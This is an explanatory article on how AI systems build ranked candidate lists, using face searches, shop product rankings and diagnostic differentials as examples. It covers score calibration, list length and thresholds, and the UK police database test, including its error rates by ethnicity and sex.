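# Why AI systems return ranked lists of candidates, and what this means for human review

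## What is a ranked list of candidates, and how is it made?

A ranked list of candidates is a set of possible answers, called candidates, that a computer system returns in order, with its best guess at the top. A candidate's rank is its place in the list. Many AI systems return such lists. A face search returns people who may be the person in a photograph, an online shop returns products that a customer may want, and a diagnostic system returns diseases that may explain a patient's symptoms. A person usually reads the list and decides what to do with it, so the way the system builds the list affects what that person can check.

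*Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a UK government guide for the public, gives an example of a face search. A woman reported that a stranger had tried to attack her after she got off a bus. Police matched CCTV footage of the man to a custody photo that was 14 years old, and arrested him 48 hours later. In this type of search, software compares the image with the custody photos in the Police National Database and returns the most similar ones. A trained operator then looks through them for a match.

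When a shopper searches for "coffee grinder" on Amazon, the page shows products in an order labeled "Featured". Amazon's help page *Searching and Browsing for Items* lists some of the factors behind this order, including how often customers bought the item, its price and description, the delivery speed, and what this shopper bought or clicked on before.

The same procedure produces both results, though they look different. The software gives each of many items a number, sorts the items by that number and shows those at the top.

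### From a photograph to a list of faces

A face search starts from a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the software into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds the face, crops it and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels. The feature extractor is a neural network that turns those pixels into a template, a long row of numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of each person, so that two pictures of one person give similar templates despite changes in lighting, angle or age.

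Skin pores, small scars and moles mostly disappear when an image is shrunk to that size, so the score cannot reflect them. A reviewer with two sharp photographs can use these details as evidence, but a blurred CCTV still may not show them.

The system holds a template for every image in the reference database, the stored pictures of known people. The comparator takes the probe's template and one stored template and computes a similarity score. A common choice is cosine similarity. Write the two templates as a and b, both scaled to length 1. The score is then

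s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

which is 1 when the two rows of numbers are identical and falls as they diverge, to −1 at the lowest. Other systems measure the straight-line distance between the templates. For templates of length 1 the squared distance equals 2 − 2s, so the two measures give different numbers and, as *ScoreShield* (2026) notes, identical rankings.

Suppose that the database holds five people, all invented, and that the comparator gives Adams 0.62, Baker 0.85, Clark 0.31, Davis 0.44 and Evans 0.81. Sorting puts them in this order:

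| Rank | Reference image | Cosine similarity | Squared distance | Same score on a scale up to 19,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baker | 0.85 | 0.30 | 16,150 |
| 2 | Evans | 0.81 | 0.38 | 15,390 |
| 3 | Adams | 0.62 | 0.76 | 11,780 |
| 4 | Davis | 0.44 | 1.12 | 8,360 |
| 5 | Clark | 0.31 | 1.38 | 5,890 |

A real database may hold millions of images, and some systems use an index to avoid comparing the probe with each one, but the output is still a ranked list. The face search that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells to developers returns matches with the highest similarity first.

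The last step is to cut the list, either by number or by threshold. A cut by number keeps the top k candidates, so with k = 3 the reviewer sees Baker, Evans and Adams. A cut by threshold keeps every candidate who reaches a set score. At 0.80 the reviewer sees Baker and Evans, and at 0.90 the list is empty. A cut by number never gives an empty list, however poor the scores are.

The two cuts serve different uses. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), from the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, calls a search with a threshold of zero "investigation" and a search with a higher threshold "identification". A casino that checks its guests against a list of card cheats needs a threshold so that most searches return no candidates. Criminal investigators seldom set one, according to the National Academies, so they receive candidates whether or not the person is in the database.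 A system can also apply both cuts at once. Sample code in *Identification and Verification API*, documentation from the biometrics company Innovatrics, sets the number of candidates to 50 and the threshold to 5000. These settings greatly affect the errors that reach the reviewer.

### From a search phrase to a page of products

A large shop has too many items to examine each one closely for every request, so it works in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the usual pipeline: a fast method picks a small subset from a catalogue that may hold billions of items, a second model scores that subset more carefully, and a final step reorders the results to serve business aims such as diversity or revenue.

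Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify*, give the details for one working system. Shopify provides the software behind millions of online shops. One of its search components generates 250 candidates for a request, scores them again and passes on the best 100, which later models then merge with candidates from keyword search and other methods. The component sorts by a weighted sum:

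0.5 × relevance + 0.3 × quality + 0.2 × the generator's own score

Relevance is a model's estimate of how well the product fits the search phrase and the shopper's profile, if there is one. Quality is based on ratings, popularity, how widespread the brand is and the shop's sales, and does not depend on the search phrase. The generator's score is the logarithm of the probability the first model gave the candidate.

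Before adding these parts together, the software rescales each one so that the lowest value among the request's candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Three products with relevance estimates of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 get 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do three poor matches with estimates of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The final number is therefore meaningful only for ordering the products within one request.

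The shop chooses the weights. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) tests a recommender that subtracts a product's estimated carbon footprint from its relevance score, with a single setting for how much the footprint counts. The setting ranges from ranking products by predicted relevance alone to ranking them by estimated carbon footprint alone. Both orders are correct outputs of the same formula. In a face search, the score measures only likeness.

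### Why a score of 0.85 is not an 85 per cent chance

Baker's score of 85 does not mean that Baker is 85 per cent likely to be the person in the probe image. The probe shows one person, so the chances of five different people can add up to at most 100 per cent, and the scores of Baker and Evans alone add up to 166.

The number also depends on the vendor's scale. The National Academies found developers who report scores from 0 to 100, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3. No standard governs these scales, and the National Academies warn against reading any such score as a probability or a "percentage match". Baker's score of 16,150 in the last column of the table is equivalent to 85 out of 100, but 85 is more misleading because it is easier to mistake for a percentage.

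Brown and Russell (2026) explain in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* that training typically pushes pictures of the same person closer together than pictures of different people, but makes no assumption about absolute distances. As a result, two pairs of faces can have the same cosine similarity but different chances of being a correct match, depending on where their templates lie among all the others. This difference often disadvantages groups with few images in the training data.

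Even a score with a clear statistical meaning need not be the chance of identity. Innovatrics scales its fingerprint scores from 0 to 1000 so that, approximately,

score = −10 × log₁₀(false accept rate)

where the false accept rate is the share of comparisons between different fingers that would pass at that score. A score of 60 thus corresponds to one in a million. But compare a print with a million prints from other people and about one of them should reach 60 by accident. If the finger's owner is not in the database, that candidate is certainly wrong, with a score that looks like near-certainty.

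The same holds for faces. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately* that every candidate is a false positive if the person is not in the database, and an investigator cannot know in advance whether that is the case. Scores also shift with image quality and with the size and make-up of the database. A score of 0.85, like Baker's, might belong to the right person in one search and to the closest of five strangers in another.

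Developers can convert scores into probabilities, but this is a separate step, called calibration. *WildFusion* (2024), which concerns the recognition of individual animals, names a common method, Platt scaling. It takes pairs of images whose identity is already known and fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B))

With the invented values A = 20 and B = −17, Baker's 0.85 becomes 50 per cent, Evans's 0.81 becomes 31 per cent and Adams's 0.62 becomes 1 per cent. The accuracy of these percentages depends on how closely the pairs used to fit the curve resemble the images in the current search.

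The conversion always turns a higher score into a higher number, so it doesn't change the order, and a list can be useful even when its scores are not probabilities. The ranking helps as long as pictures of the same person usually score higher than pictures of other people. In one search that the National Academies describe, with a heavily blurred photo and a database of 12 million people, one algorithm put the true match at rank 16 and another put it at rank 42. Neither result could identify anyone by itself, but a reviewer with a list of 50 from either algorithm would have seen the right face among 49 wrong ones.

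A ranked list always puts someone at rank 1, however low the score. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between scores. Baker leads Evans by 0.04, while Evans leads Adams by 0.19. The order of the scores isn't always the order of likelihood, either. When Brown and Russell take account of where a pair of templates lies, some pairs change rank.

### One right answer or many acceptable ones

The question "Who is this?" has at most one right answer. A database may hold several pictures of one person, so more than one candidate can be correct, but all the correct candidates show the same person. The list may also contain no correct candidate. The reviewer's task is to look for errors, including accepting a candidate when none is correct.

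"What might I buy?" is a different type of question. Kangaspunta and colleagues observe that many products can suit one search, including products that no buyer has yet seen. This makes it hard to tell which list is better, as their tests show. They trained their generator further, rewarding it for products that a separate model judged relevant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judged relevance of the top ten rose from 0.281 to 0.297, but the share of buyers' actual purchases among the top ten fell from 0.284 to 0.278. Because buyers cannot purchase a product that the shop never showed them, the researchers do not conclude that the new list was worse, and they leave open whether the new products would have sold more or less.

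A shopper who passes over the first seven grinders and buys the eighth is expressing a preference, not correcting a mistake by the shop, and the eighth grinder is a good result for her because she chose it. An operator's choice doesn't make a candidate correct. If he picks Evans and the man in the footage is Baker, he has identified the wrong man. The shopper can also change the order of the list. Amazon lets her sort by price, customer reviews, newest arrivals or best sellers, and none of these orders is more correct than the others.

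The same shop can receive some searches that have one right answer and others that have several good ones. Amazon's self-publishing service, KDP, tells authors that some customers know exactly which book they want and others need help choosing. If a customer wants a particular title, a search that returns only similar books has failed.

### Checking and challenge

Review can mean that the person using the list checks it, or that a person affected by the list challenges it. These are often different people.

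British police check the results of a search twice. The operator compares the returned images with the probe image and decides whether any of them match. An investigating officer then repeats the comparison and considers the other evidence. The suspect takes part in neither check. The UK government guide has a single line on challenging the police, which refers people to the courts. People ranked lower on the list also have an interest, since the reviewer has to rule them out one by one, and the procedure includes no step for telling them that their faces came up.

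In a shop, checking a ranked list is easy and mostly harmless. Amazon describes its order as a prediction of the "best fit" for the customer, and a customer who disagrees can scroll down. A seller may still object to the order. *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products* (The Markup, 2021) describes the case of Robert Gomez, whose coffee grinder had been among his best sellers on Amazon for more than two years. He said that Amazon-brand grinders immediately reached the top three results for "coffee grinder", and that they ranked high because they were Amazon's. A shopper who was content with any of the three had no reason to change the order, and Gomez could not re-sort her results. He could at least run the same search and see the order, which a man on a police candidate list cannot do.

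## Why give several candidates instead of one answer?

Any system that can rank candidates can also return only the first. A reviewer can check one picture of Baker faster than pictures of Baker, Evans and Adams. Designers accept this extra work for several reasons, not all of which require the same kind of list.

### The reasons for a longer list

The right answer is often near the top of the list but not first. For face searches without a threshold, NIST found that reviewing 50 candidates instead of one can cut misses by up to half. The right face usually ranks low because one of the two photos is poor or because they were taken many years apart. Some tests of diagnostic systems give credit for right answers that aren't ranked first. *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that diagnose from pathology slides, grades the model's main diagnosis and separately records whether the right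 disease appears anywhere among the diagnoses the model offers.

The reader of a list may also have, or be able to get, evidence that the system lacks. An officer may know that Baker was in prison on the day of the attack, which comparing photographs could not reveal. Doctors call a list of possible diseases a differential diagnosis, and they use it to decide what to test for. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tracked a clinical AI system's differential through 546 hospital admissions. The true disease ranked first in 71.4 per cent of runs based on the patient's history alone, and in 93.3 per cent after the tests.

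One of these patients had multiple sclerosis and a severe headache. The system first gave subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) a probability of 0.79. A normal head scan moved it out of first place. An MRI then lowered the probability of meningitis from 0.43 to 0.12, but the chemistry of the spinal fluid raised it to 0.76, and meningitis was the correct diagnosis. If the system had hidden every disease below 0.20, the doctor would not have seen meningitis on the list just before the spinal fluid result.

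Some requests are ambiguous. *Less is More* (Chen and Karger, 2006) gives the example of "Trojan horse", which can mean a type of malware or the wooden horse of the Trojan War. A system that returns one result has to guess which one the user meant, while a list can cover both.

In other cases, several answers are acceptable, as with coffee grinders, or are useful together. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) tested software that finds slides similar to the one a pathologist is examining. Four pathologists diagnosed a set of cases unaided, then diagnosed them again a month later with the five most similar slides beside each one. When they looked for the spread of breast cancer, all four agreed on 60 per cent of cases unaided and 76 per cent with the similar slides, and the accuracy of their majority vote rose from 92 to 100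 per cent. The unaided round always came first, so the pathologists may have improved partly because they had seen the cases before, although the month's gap makes this less likely.

Finally, an organization may want a person to make the decision. SWGDE, a US working group that publishes guidance on digital evidence, said in 2022 that a candidate returned by a face search is a lead, not a positive identification. This is clearer when the search returns several faces instead of one, because they cannot all belong to the person in the photograph, though a list does not ensure that the reviewer decides well.

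Physicians were drawing up lists of possible diagnoses, called differentials, long before AI. At the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, an expert physician hears a puzzling case and offers a differential before naming a final diagnosis. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) used 302 published cases from these conferences to test how well a language model drew up differentials alone and how well it helped clinicians draw up their own.

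### Why the most probable candidate goes first

A system that returns several candidates needs a rule for ordering them. The standard rule is the probability ranking principle, which *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) analysed for document searches ("IR" is information retrieval). A document is relevant if it is useful to the person who asked. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* states that a system's results will be the best obtainable from its data if it ranks documents by their probability of relevance and estimates those probabilities as accurately as the data allow.

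The argument starts with a single document that has a probability p of being relevant. Let C₀ be the cost of returning an irrelevant document and C₁ the cost of leaving out a relevant one. Returning the document has an expected cost of C₀(1 − p), and leaving it out has an expected cost of C₁p. The system should therefore return it when

p > C₀ / (C₀ + C₁)

If missing a relevant document is as bad as returning a useless one, the system should return every document with a probability of relevance above 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.2. Changing these weights moves the threshold, but it never justifies returning a document with a probability of 0.3 while leaving out one with 0.6. The best selection always consists of the most probable documents, so a list in order of probability gives the best selection wherever the reader stops. *The PRP with retrieval costs*,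 a page of an online textbook, applies the same weights one rank at a time and gets the same order.

The principle assumes, among other things, that the probabilities are accurate, which *Probabilistic Retrieval* calls "extremely troublesome" because the system does not know which documents are relevant. A face search that sorts by similarity score follows the principle only if a higher score always means a higher chance of a match, but Brown and Russell found pairs of faces for which this is not true.

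Ranking by probability depends on the reader going through the list in order, as *Introductory review to quantum information retrieval* (2020) points out, but real readers skip. *A New Ranking Principle for Multimedia Information Retrieval* treats probability order as a special case in which each item takes about the same time to check. It can make sense to check a photograph before a ten-minute video even if the photograph is somewhat less likely to be the right item.

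Relevance can also be a matter of degree. Probability alone cannot determine whether a grinder that is certain to be adequate should rank above one that has an even chance of being perfect. *Ranking in Principle* (Robertson and Belkin, 1978) concludes that ranking by degree and ranking by probability are each inadequate alone, and that no single principle can replace the two.

Robertson saw the main difficulty as the principle's treatment of each document independently of the rest. A document's usefulness often depends on what the reader has already seen. For example, a second article with the same facts as the first may be just as relevant to the question but add nothing.

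This difficulty hardly arises in a search for one person. Only one person can be right, so the chance that the list includes him is the sum of the candidates' separate chances. Baker's calibrated 50 per cent and Evans's 31 per cent add up to 81 per cent, and no other pair gives more. The exception is a second picture of someone already on the list, such as Baker. It may help the reviewer compare, but it takes up a place that could have gone to someone else and does not raise the chance that the right man is on the list.

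### When the second candidate repeats the first

The principle of ranking documents by their probability of relevance can fail when a request is ambiguous. The best-known counterexample comes from the information scientist W. S. Cooper, whom Robertson also credited with the principle. According to *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (2013), Robertson's paper included the counterexample. *Ranking in Information Retrieval* (Li, 2010) gives a version with numbers. Suppose that 150 users enter the same request. Any one of documents 1 to 9 would satisfy 100 of them, and only document 10 would satisfy the other 50. Each of the first nine documents then has a 2/3 chance of being relevant to the next user and document 10 has a 1/3 chance, so the principle puts document 10 last.

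Moving document 10 up to second place has these effects:

| | Order of probability: 1, 2, 3 … 10 | Varied order: 1, 10, 2 … 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of relevant documents in the top two | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Users who find something useful in the top two | 100 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Average number of useless documents before the first useful one | 3.00 | 0.33 |

The order of probability does give more relevant documents. But they all go to the same 100 users, who needed only one each.

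Chen and Karger propose a method for users who need just one good result. It puts the document most likely to be relevant first, recalculates the probabilities as if that document were useless, and puts the document that is now most likely to be relevant second. In Cooper's example, a user for whom document 1 is useless must belong to the group of 50. The probability that document 2 is relevant therefore falls from 2/3 to zero, while the probability for document 10 rises from 1/3 to 1, so document 10 takes second place. On a standard collection of test searches, their method found at least one relevant document more often than ranking by the original probabilities did.

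Users differ in how many relevant documents they need, so Chen and Karger let the designer choose how many the top of the list should contain. A target of one favours a varied list. If every document has to be relevant, the system should keep to the most likely meaning of the request, even though the whole list will sometimes be wrong.

An older method measures repetition directly. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, called it maximal marginal relevance, or MMR. The system fills the list one place at a time, each time choosing the item with the highest value of

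λ × (similarity to the request) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the most similar item already chosen)

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the formula ranks items by relevance alone, and at 0 it ranks them only by how different they are from each other.

Take three invented products for the search "coffee grinder". A black electric grinder has a similarity to the request of 0.90, the same model in white has 0.88, and a hand grinder has 0.70. The two electric grinders have a similarity to each other of 0.95, and each has a similarity of 0.30 to the hand grinder. The black grinder comes first, since it has the highest relevance and there is nothing yet for it to repeat. With λ = 0.7, the values for second place are

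white grinder: 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.331

hand grinder: 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.400

The hand grinder moves up to second place, although it fits the request less well. If λ rises above about 0.78, the white grinder takes second place again. A shopper who wants an electric grinder and cares about its colour would prefer the higher setting.

Carbonell and Goldstein tried the method on five undergraduates without telling them how the two lists were ordered. Four of the five chose MMR for a search task. They found it better for getting an overview, and ordinary ranking better for looking at related documents within a narrow topic. Five students are too few to establish much, but the result fits Carbonell and Goldstein's advice to start a search with a low λ and raise it later.

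They also say to leave variety out when relevant items are few or when the user must find nearly all of them. A police search meets the first condition. Two similar people, unlike two similar grinders, cannot replace each other. If Evans looks very much like Baker, MMR would push Evans down the list for that reason, even though Evans may be the man in the footage.

### Training a system to give several answers

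MMR reorders candidates after a system has scored them. *Multiple Choice Learning* (Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli, 2012) deals with an earlier stage, training. Developers usually train a model to give one answer and then take its top few. In software that cuts an object out of a photograph, the researchers found that these top few were nearly identical. If the first cut-out was poor, the others were too, so extra answers hardly reduced the error.

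There is only one correct cut-out, just as there is only one right person in a face search, but a cut-out can be partly right. The researchers measured error as the share of pixels on the wrong side of the outline, so two outlines that differ by a few pixels have almost the same error.

Their method trains several predictors together and judges them as a group:

loss of the set = the smallest loss of any answer in it

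Six predictors each produced a cut-out for the same photograph, with errors of 16.59, 2.12, 11.54, 11.34, 77.91 and 65.34 per cent. The errors average about 31 per cent, but the loss of the set is 2.12 because it counts only the best answer.

During training, the software assigns each example to whichever predictor currently handles it best, then retrains each predictor on its assigned examples. It repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The predictors come to specialize. For example, one in the cut-out experiment tended to treat foliage as the object, which is wrong for most pictures but right for a picture of a plant. With up to six predictors, the best answer in the set was more accurate than the best answer from methods that drew varied answers from one model or trained separate models on groups of similar photographs.

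This way of judging a set assumes that somebody will pick the best answer. Five absurd cut-outs add nothing to the loss if the sixth is good. The assumption is reasonable for a photo editor, who can see at a glance which outline fits, but less so for a reviewer with 50 similar faces, who does not know which one is right or whether any of them is. Guzman-Rivera and his colleagues did not test their sets on users but named this as a next step. *CaseScope* makes a similar assumption when it gives credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere among those offered, since a doctor still has to choose it.

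### What an extra candidate costs

A small calculation shows how much depends on the person who chooses. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that the right item is first in 70 per cent of cases and among the top five in 90 per cent. Checking one candidate costs 1, and missing the right item costs 50. The reviewer checks every candidate and always recognises the right one. The average cost per search is then

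one candidate: 1 + 0.30 × 50 = 16

five candidates: 5 + 0.10 × 50 = 10

The four extra checks cost 4 and save 10 in misses, so the longer list is better.

Now suppose that the reviewer makes mistakes, and makes more of them with a longer list. Shown only one candidate, she recognises the right item 95 per cent of the time. Shown five, she recognises it 80 per cent of the time. With one candidate she finds the right item in 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5 per cent of cases, and with five in 0.90 × 0.80 = 72 per cent. The costs become

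one candidate: 1 + 0.335 × 50 = 17.75

five candidates: 5 + 0.28 × 50 = 19

The longer list still finds the right item more often, but that gain is now worth only 2.75, while the extra checks still cost 4. The shorter list now costs less overall, even though the ranking software hasn't changed.

The result depends on the numbers used. Five candidates would again be the better choice if the reviewer recognised the right item among them at least 83 per cent of the time, or if the penalty for a miss were more than about 73. A hospital looking for a fatal but treatable disease can therefore justify a longer list than a shop can, even with the same software and equally fallible reviewers.

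The example leaves out the harm done when a reviewer accepts a wrong candidate. In a face search this may be the most serious harm, and it falls on someone other than the reviewer. With these numbers, and at most one right person per search, a list of one contains 0.3 wrong people on average and a list of five contains 4.1, any of whom the reviewer could pick by mistake. If the calculation counted this harm, the longer list would have to include the right person much more often to be worthwhile.

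### When one answer or none is better

Some systems have to act without a reviewer, such as an automatic gate at a gym or on a cruise ship, which either opens or stays shut. For this use, NIST describes a system that returns one candidate and applies a high threshold, with staff stepping in only when the gate turns somebody away. If the system returned five possible members each time, somebody would have to choose among them at the gate.

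Watchlist searches, like the casino's check for card cheats, should usually return nobody. If 10,000 travellers passed a camera used to find deportees in a day and the system returned five candidates for each, reviewers would face 50,000 comparisons, nearly all of them pointless. A high threshold avoids most of this work, but it also misses some people on the list because their pictures score too low. NIST describes this as a tradeoff for reducing reviewers' work.

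Long lists are also less useful when a decision is urgent. A guard who has a few seconds before a traveller leaves the hall can compare one face, perhaps two. A car that detects something in the road has to brake before anyone could read a list of what it might be.

Readers can lose patience with a list even when nothing is urgent. *Click Efficiency* (2011) shows that ordering items by probability is best when readers leave the list only by clicking on a result. If they may also give up, a different order can be best, because an item that drives people away keeps them from seeing the items below it. A shop therefore has a reason to leave out a weak product even if a few customers would have bought it.

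Lastly, a system can become so accurate that candidates after the first are almost all wrong. In NIST's 2018 tests with good mugshots, the most accurate algorithm ranked the right person first so often that, in searches for people in the database, checking the next 49 candidates would have found the right person in only about one more search in 2,000. NIST points out that when the person is not in the database, a reviewer may check all 50 candidates and find no match.

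## How do list length and threshold change what a face search returns?

If the person in a probe image is not in the database, the search settings determine whether the reviewer sees 50 strangers, two or none. A search can apply both a maximum number of candidates and a threshold, in which case the stricter limit sets the length of the list.

Different settings can return the same list for one photograph and different lists for another. In the example of the five invented people, Baker scores 0.85, Evans 0.81, Adams 0.62, Davis 0.44 and Clark 0.31. With a maximum of two candidates and a threshold of 0.40, the reviewer sees Baker and Evans, because the maximum cuts off Adams and Davis. With a maximum of 50 and a threshold of 0.80, she also sees Baker and Evans, because nobody else scores high enough.

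Suppose the next photograph shows a man who is not in the database, and the two most similar people in it score 0.60 and 0.55. The first pair of settings returns both people, while the second correctly returns an empty list.

### Searching with and without a threshold

NIST measures its two modes of search differently. For investigation, which has no threshold, it measures how often the right person is among the first 1, 10 or 50 candidates. For identification, where a search can return nobody, it measures two rates.

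The true positive identification rate (TPIR) concerns people who are in the database:

TPIR = searches that return the right person ÷ all searches for people in the database

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) concerns people who are not:

FPIR = searches that return anybody ÷ all searches for people not in the database

A longer list can raise the TPIR because it may include the right person even if they rank low. It cannot change the FPIR, because a list of strangers counts as one error whether it has one name or 200. Without a threshold, the FPIR is 100 per cent for every algorithm, however accurate, because the search always returns somebody.

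Vendors use different scales for similarity scores, so NIST cannot compare algorithms by giving them all the same threshold. In identification mode, it sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same false positive identification rate (FPIR), then compares how many people each one misses.

Live facial recognition, in which police cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, is an example of identification. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, some of these systems use a threshold of 0.6. At that threshold, the Metropolitan Police's system produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. A threshold of 0.6 would be a poor choice for the software behind the Police National Database because, even at 0.7, it returns other people's faces in about a third of searches for people who are not in the database.

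### The test of the Police National Database software

That figure comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report on its test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search the database. The laboratory is the UK's national measurement institute, and the Home Office commissioned the test.

The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The laboratory added one custody-style picture of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photos from the Metropolitan Police. It then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteers' other pictures. For another 3,914 searches, it left the volunteer's picture out of the database, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person.

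Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches (99.91 per cent) and second in two. It could not process the photograph in the remaining search. Each search returned 200 candidates, so the 198 places below second added nearly 700,000 candidates in total without finding the right person in any more searches.

In the searches for people who are not in the database, all 200 candidates on a list of 200 are the wrong person. A threshold can prevent this, but better ranking cannot, because there is no right person to move to the top.

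The laboratory tested five thresholds:

| Threshold | Right person returned, if in the database (TPIR) | Somebody returned, if the person is not in the database (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removes more than nine-tenths of the wrong lists and loses only 0.8 per cent of the people who are in the database. Raising it to 0.90 removes the few wrong lists that remain but loses another 7.1 per cent. Without a threshold, the software missed the right person in only one of 3,513 searches, but at 0.90 it misses the right person in about one search in 12.

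The zero at 0.90 means no errors occurred in 3,914 searches. These searches used several pictures each of only 401 people, so the true rate could be somewhat above zero.

### What 1,000 searches would return

The two percentages in each row describe different kinds of search, and a reviewer does not know which kind she is looking at. She needs to know how many of the lists that reach her contain the right person, which also depends on how often the people police search for are in the database.

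Suppose that police run 1,000 searches and that the person is in the database in 100 of them. At a threshold of 0.70 the numbers are

right person returned: 100 × 0.998 ≈ 100

only strangers returned: 900 × 0.326 ≈ 293

The reviewer receives about 393 lists with at least one candidate, and about a quarter of them contain the right person. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Threshold | Lists with the right person | Lists of strangers only | Share of non-empty lists with the right person | People in the database who are missed |
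|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 293 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 99 | 24 | 80% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 92 | 0 | 100% | 8 |

The counts are rounded. A list that contains the right person may also include strangers, so these shares are not the chance that any one candidate is correct.

The results depend heavily on how many of the people searched for are in the database. If 500 of the 1,000 were in it, about 75 per cent of the non-empty lists at a threshold of 0.70 would contain the right person, compared with only 3 per cent if 10 were. A police force that searches mostly for repeat offenders will therefore get more useful lists than one that searches for anybody caught on camera, even with the same software and threshold.

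### Why real searches are harder

The volunteers' pictures were in focus, with the whole face visible and about 200 pixels between the eyes. Some volunteers wore sunglasses or hats, and the lighting varied, but the quality was generally good. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that police images usually come from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells or social media. Inspectors found police uploading blurred photographs and frames with several faces, according to a Guardian report relayed in UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*.

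For 28 of the test images, the first result looked wrong, in some cases because the software could not find the eyes or had picked up a small face in the background. The laboratory could mark the position of the eyes in these images by hand and run the search again.

A blurred picture of Baker will probably score lower against his custody photo than a sharp one. A threshold that keeps the right person in 99 per cent of searches with good photographs may therefore miss that person much more often with CCTV stills. The National Physical Laboratory notes that users may have to adjust the threshold to the type of image. A single threshold cannot suit both a selfie and a picture of a distant figure, which is one reason to vary the length of the list with the uncertainty of each case.

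The real database is also much larger, with about 19 million images, more than 100 times as many as in the test. More strangers mean more chances that one of them looks like the person in the photograph. If every stranger's image had the same small and independent chance of reaching the threshold, the FPIR for the larger database would be

1 − (1 − FPIR in the test)^(19,000,000 ÷ 180,000)

At a threshold of 0.85, this raises 0.2 per cent to about 19 per cent, and at 0.80 it raises 2.7 per cent to about 94 per cent. The assumption is too simple to give a forecast, since a database holds several pictures of some people and some faces have more lookalikes than others. But the results show why the 80 per cent in the table above may be far too optimistic for the real system.

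### Who appears on the lists

The errors also fall unevenly. The table shows how often the software returned a stranger at two lower thresholds, and how often it found the right person at the highest one, according to who was in the probe image:

| Person in the probe image | Stranger returned at 0.70 | Stranger returned at 0.80 | Right person returned at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
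| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for an absent Black woman was almost 100 times as likely to return somebody as a search for an absent white woman. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women, and their rate of 9.9 per cent has a standard error of 2.6 points. The rate was 5.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29, compared with 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

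Black men had a low rate of false lists at 0.80 but were the group the software missed most often at 0.90. A strict threshold thus removes the inequality in false lists but creates one in misses. A miss has different consequences from a false list. A man whom the search misses is treated as if he had no custody photo, which hardly harms him but may matter a great deal to the victim of the crime.

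A false list harms people in the database, who may become suspects, rather than the unknown person in the photograph. Most candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so a high error rate in searches for Black women mainly puts other Black women on the lists.

The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be at rank 1 in searches for absent people if the probe images had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as police arrests. White men make up about 69 per cent of that mix and Black women about 1 per cent. From the laboratory's percentages, 1,000 such searches would put roughly these numbers of people at rank 1:

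| | No threshold | Threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 40 | 12 |
| White men | 470 | 38 |
| All six groups | 1,000 | 130 |

The threshold reduces the number of white men wrongly returned at rank 1 by about 92 per cent, and the number of Black women by about 70 per cent. Black women's share of the wrong candidates therefore rises from 4 to 9 per cent, even though fewer of them appear. Someone who looked only at the shares would wrongly conclude that the threshold had made things worse for Black women.

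These numbers partly reflect the test's design. Its database held about as many Black women as white men, so the software had an unusually large number of Black women to choose from. The laboratory also found that who appears on the lists can depend more on the mix of people in the probe images than on the algorithm's bias. A fairer algorithm alone would not produce balanced lists if police mostly searched for people from one group.

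### Why police raised the threshold and lowered it again

British police had to choose between these effects in 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK. A review by the National Physical Laboratory had found that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained, and the council reversed the decision.

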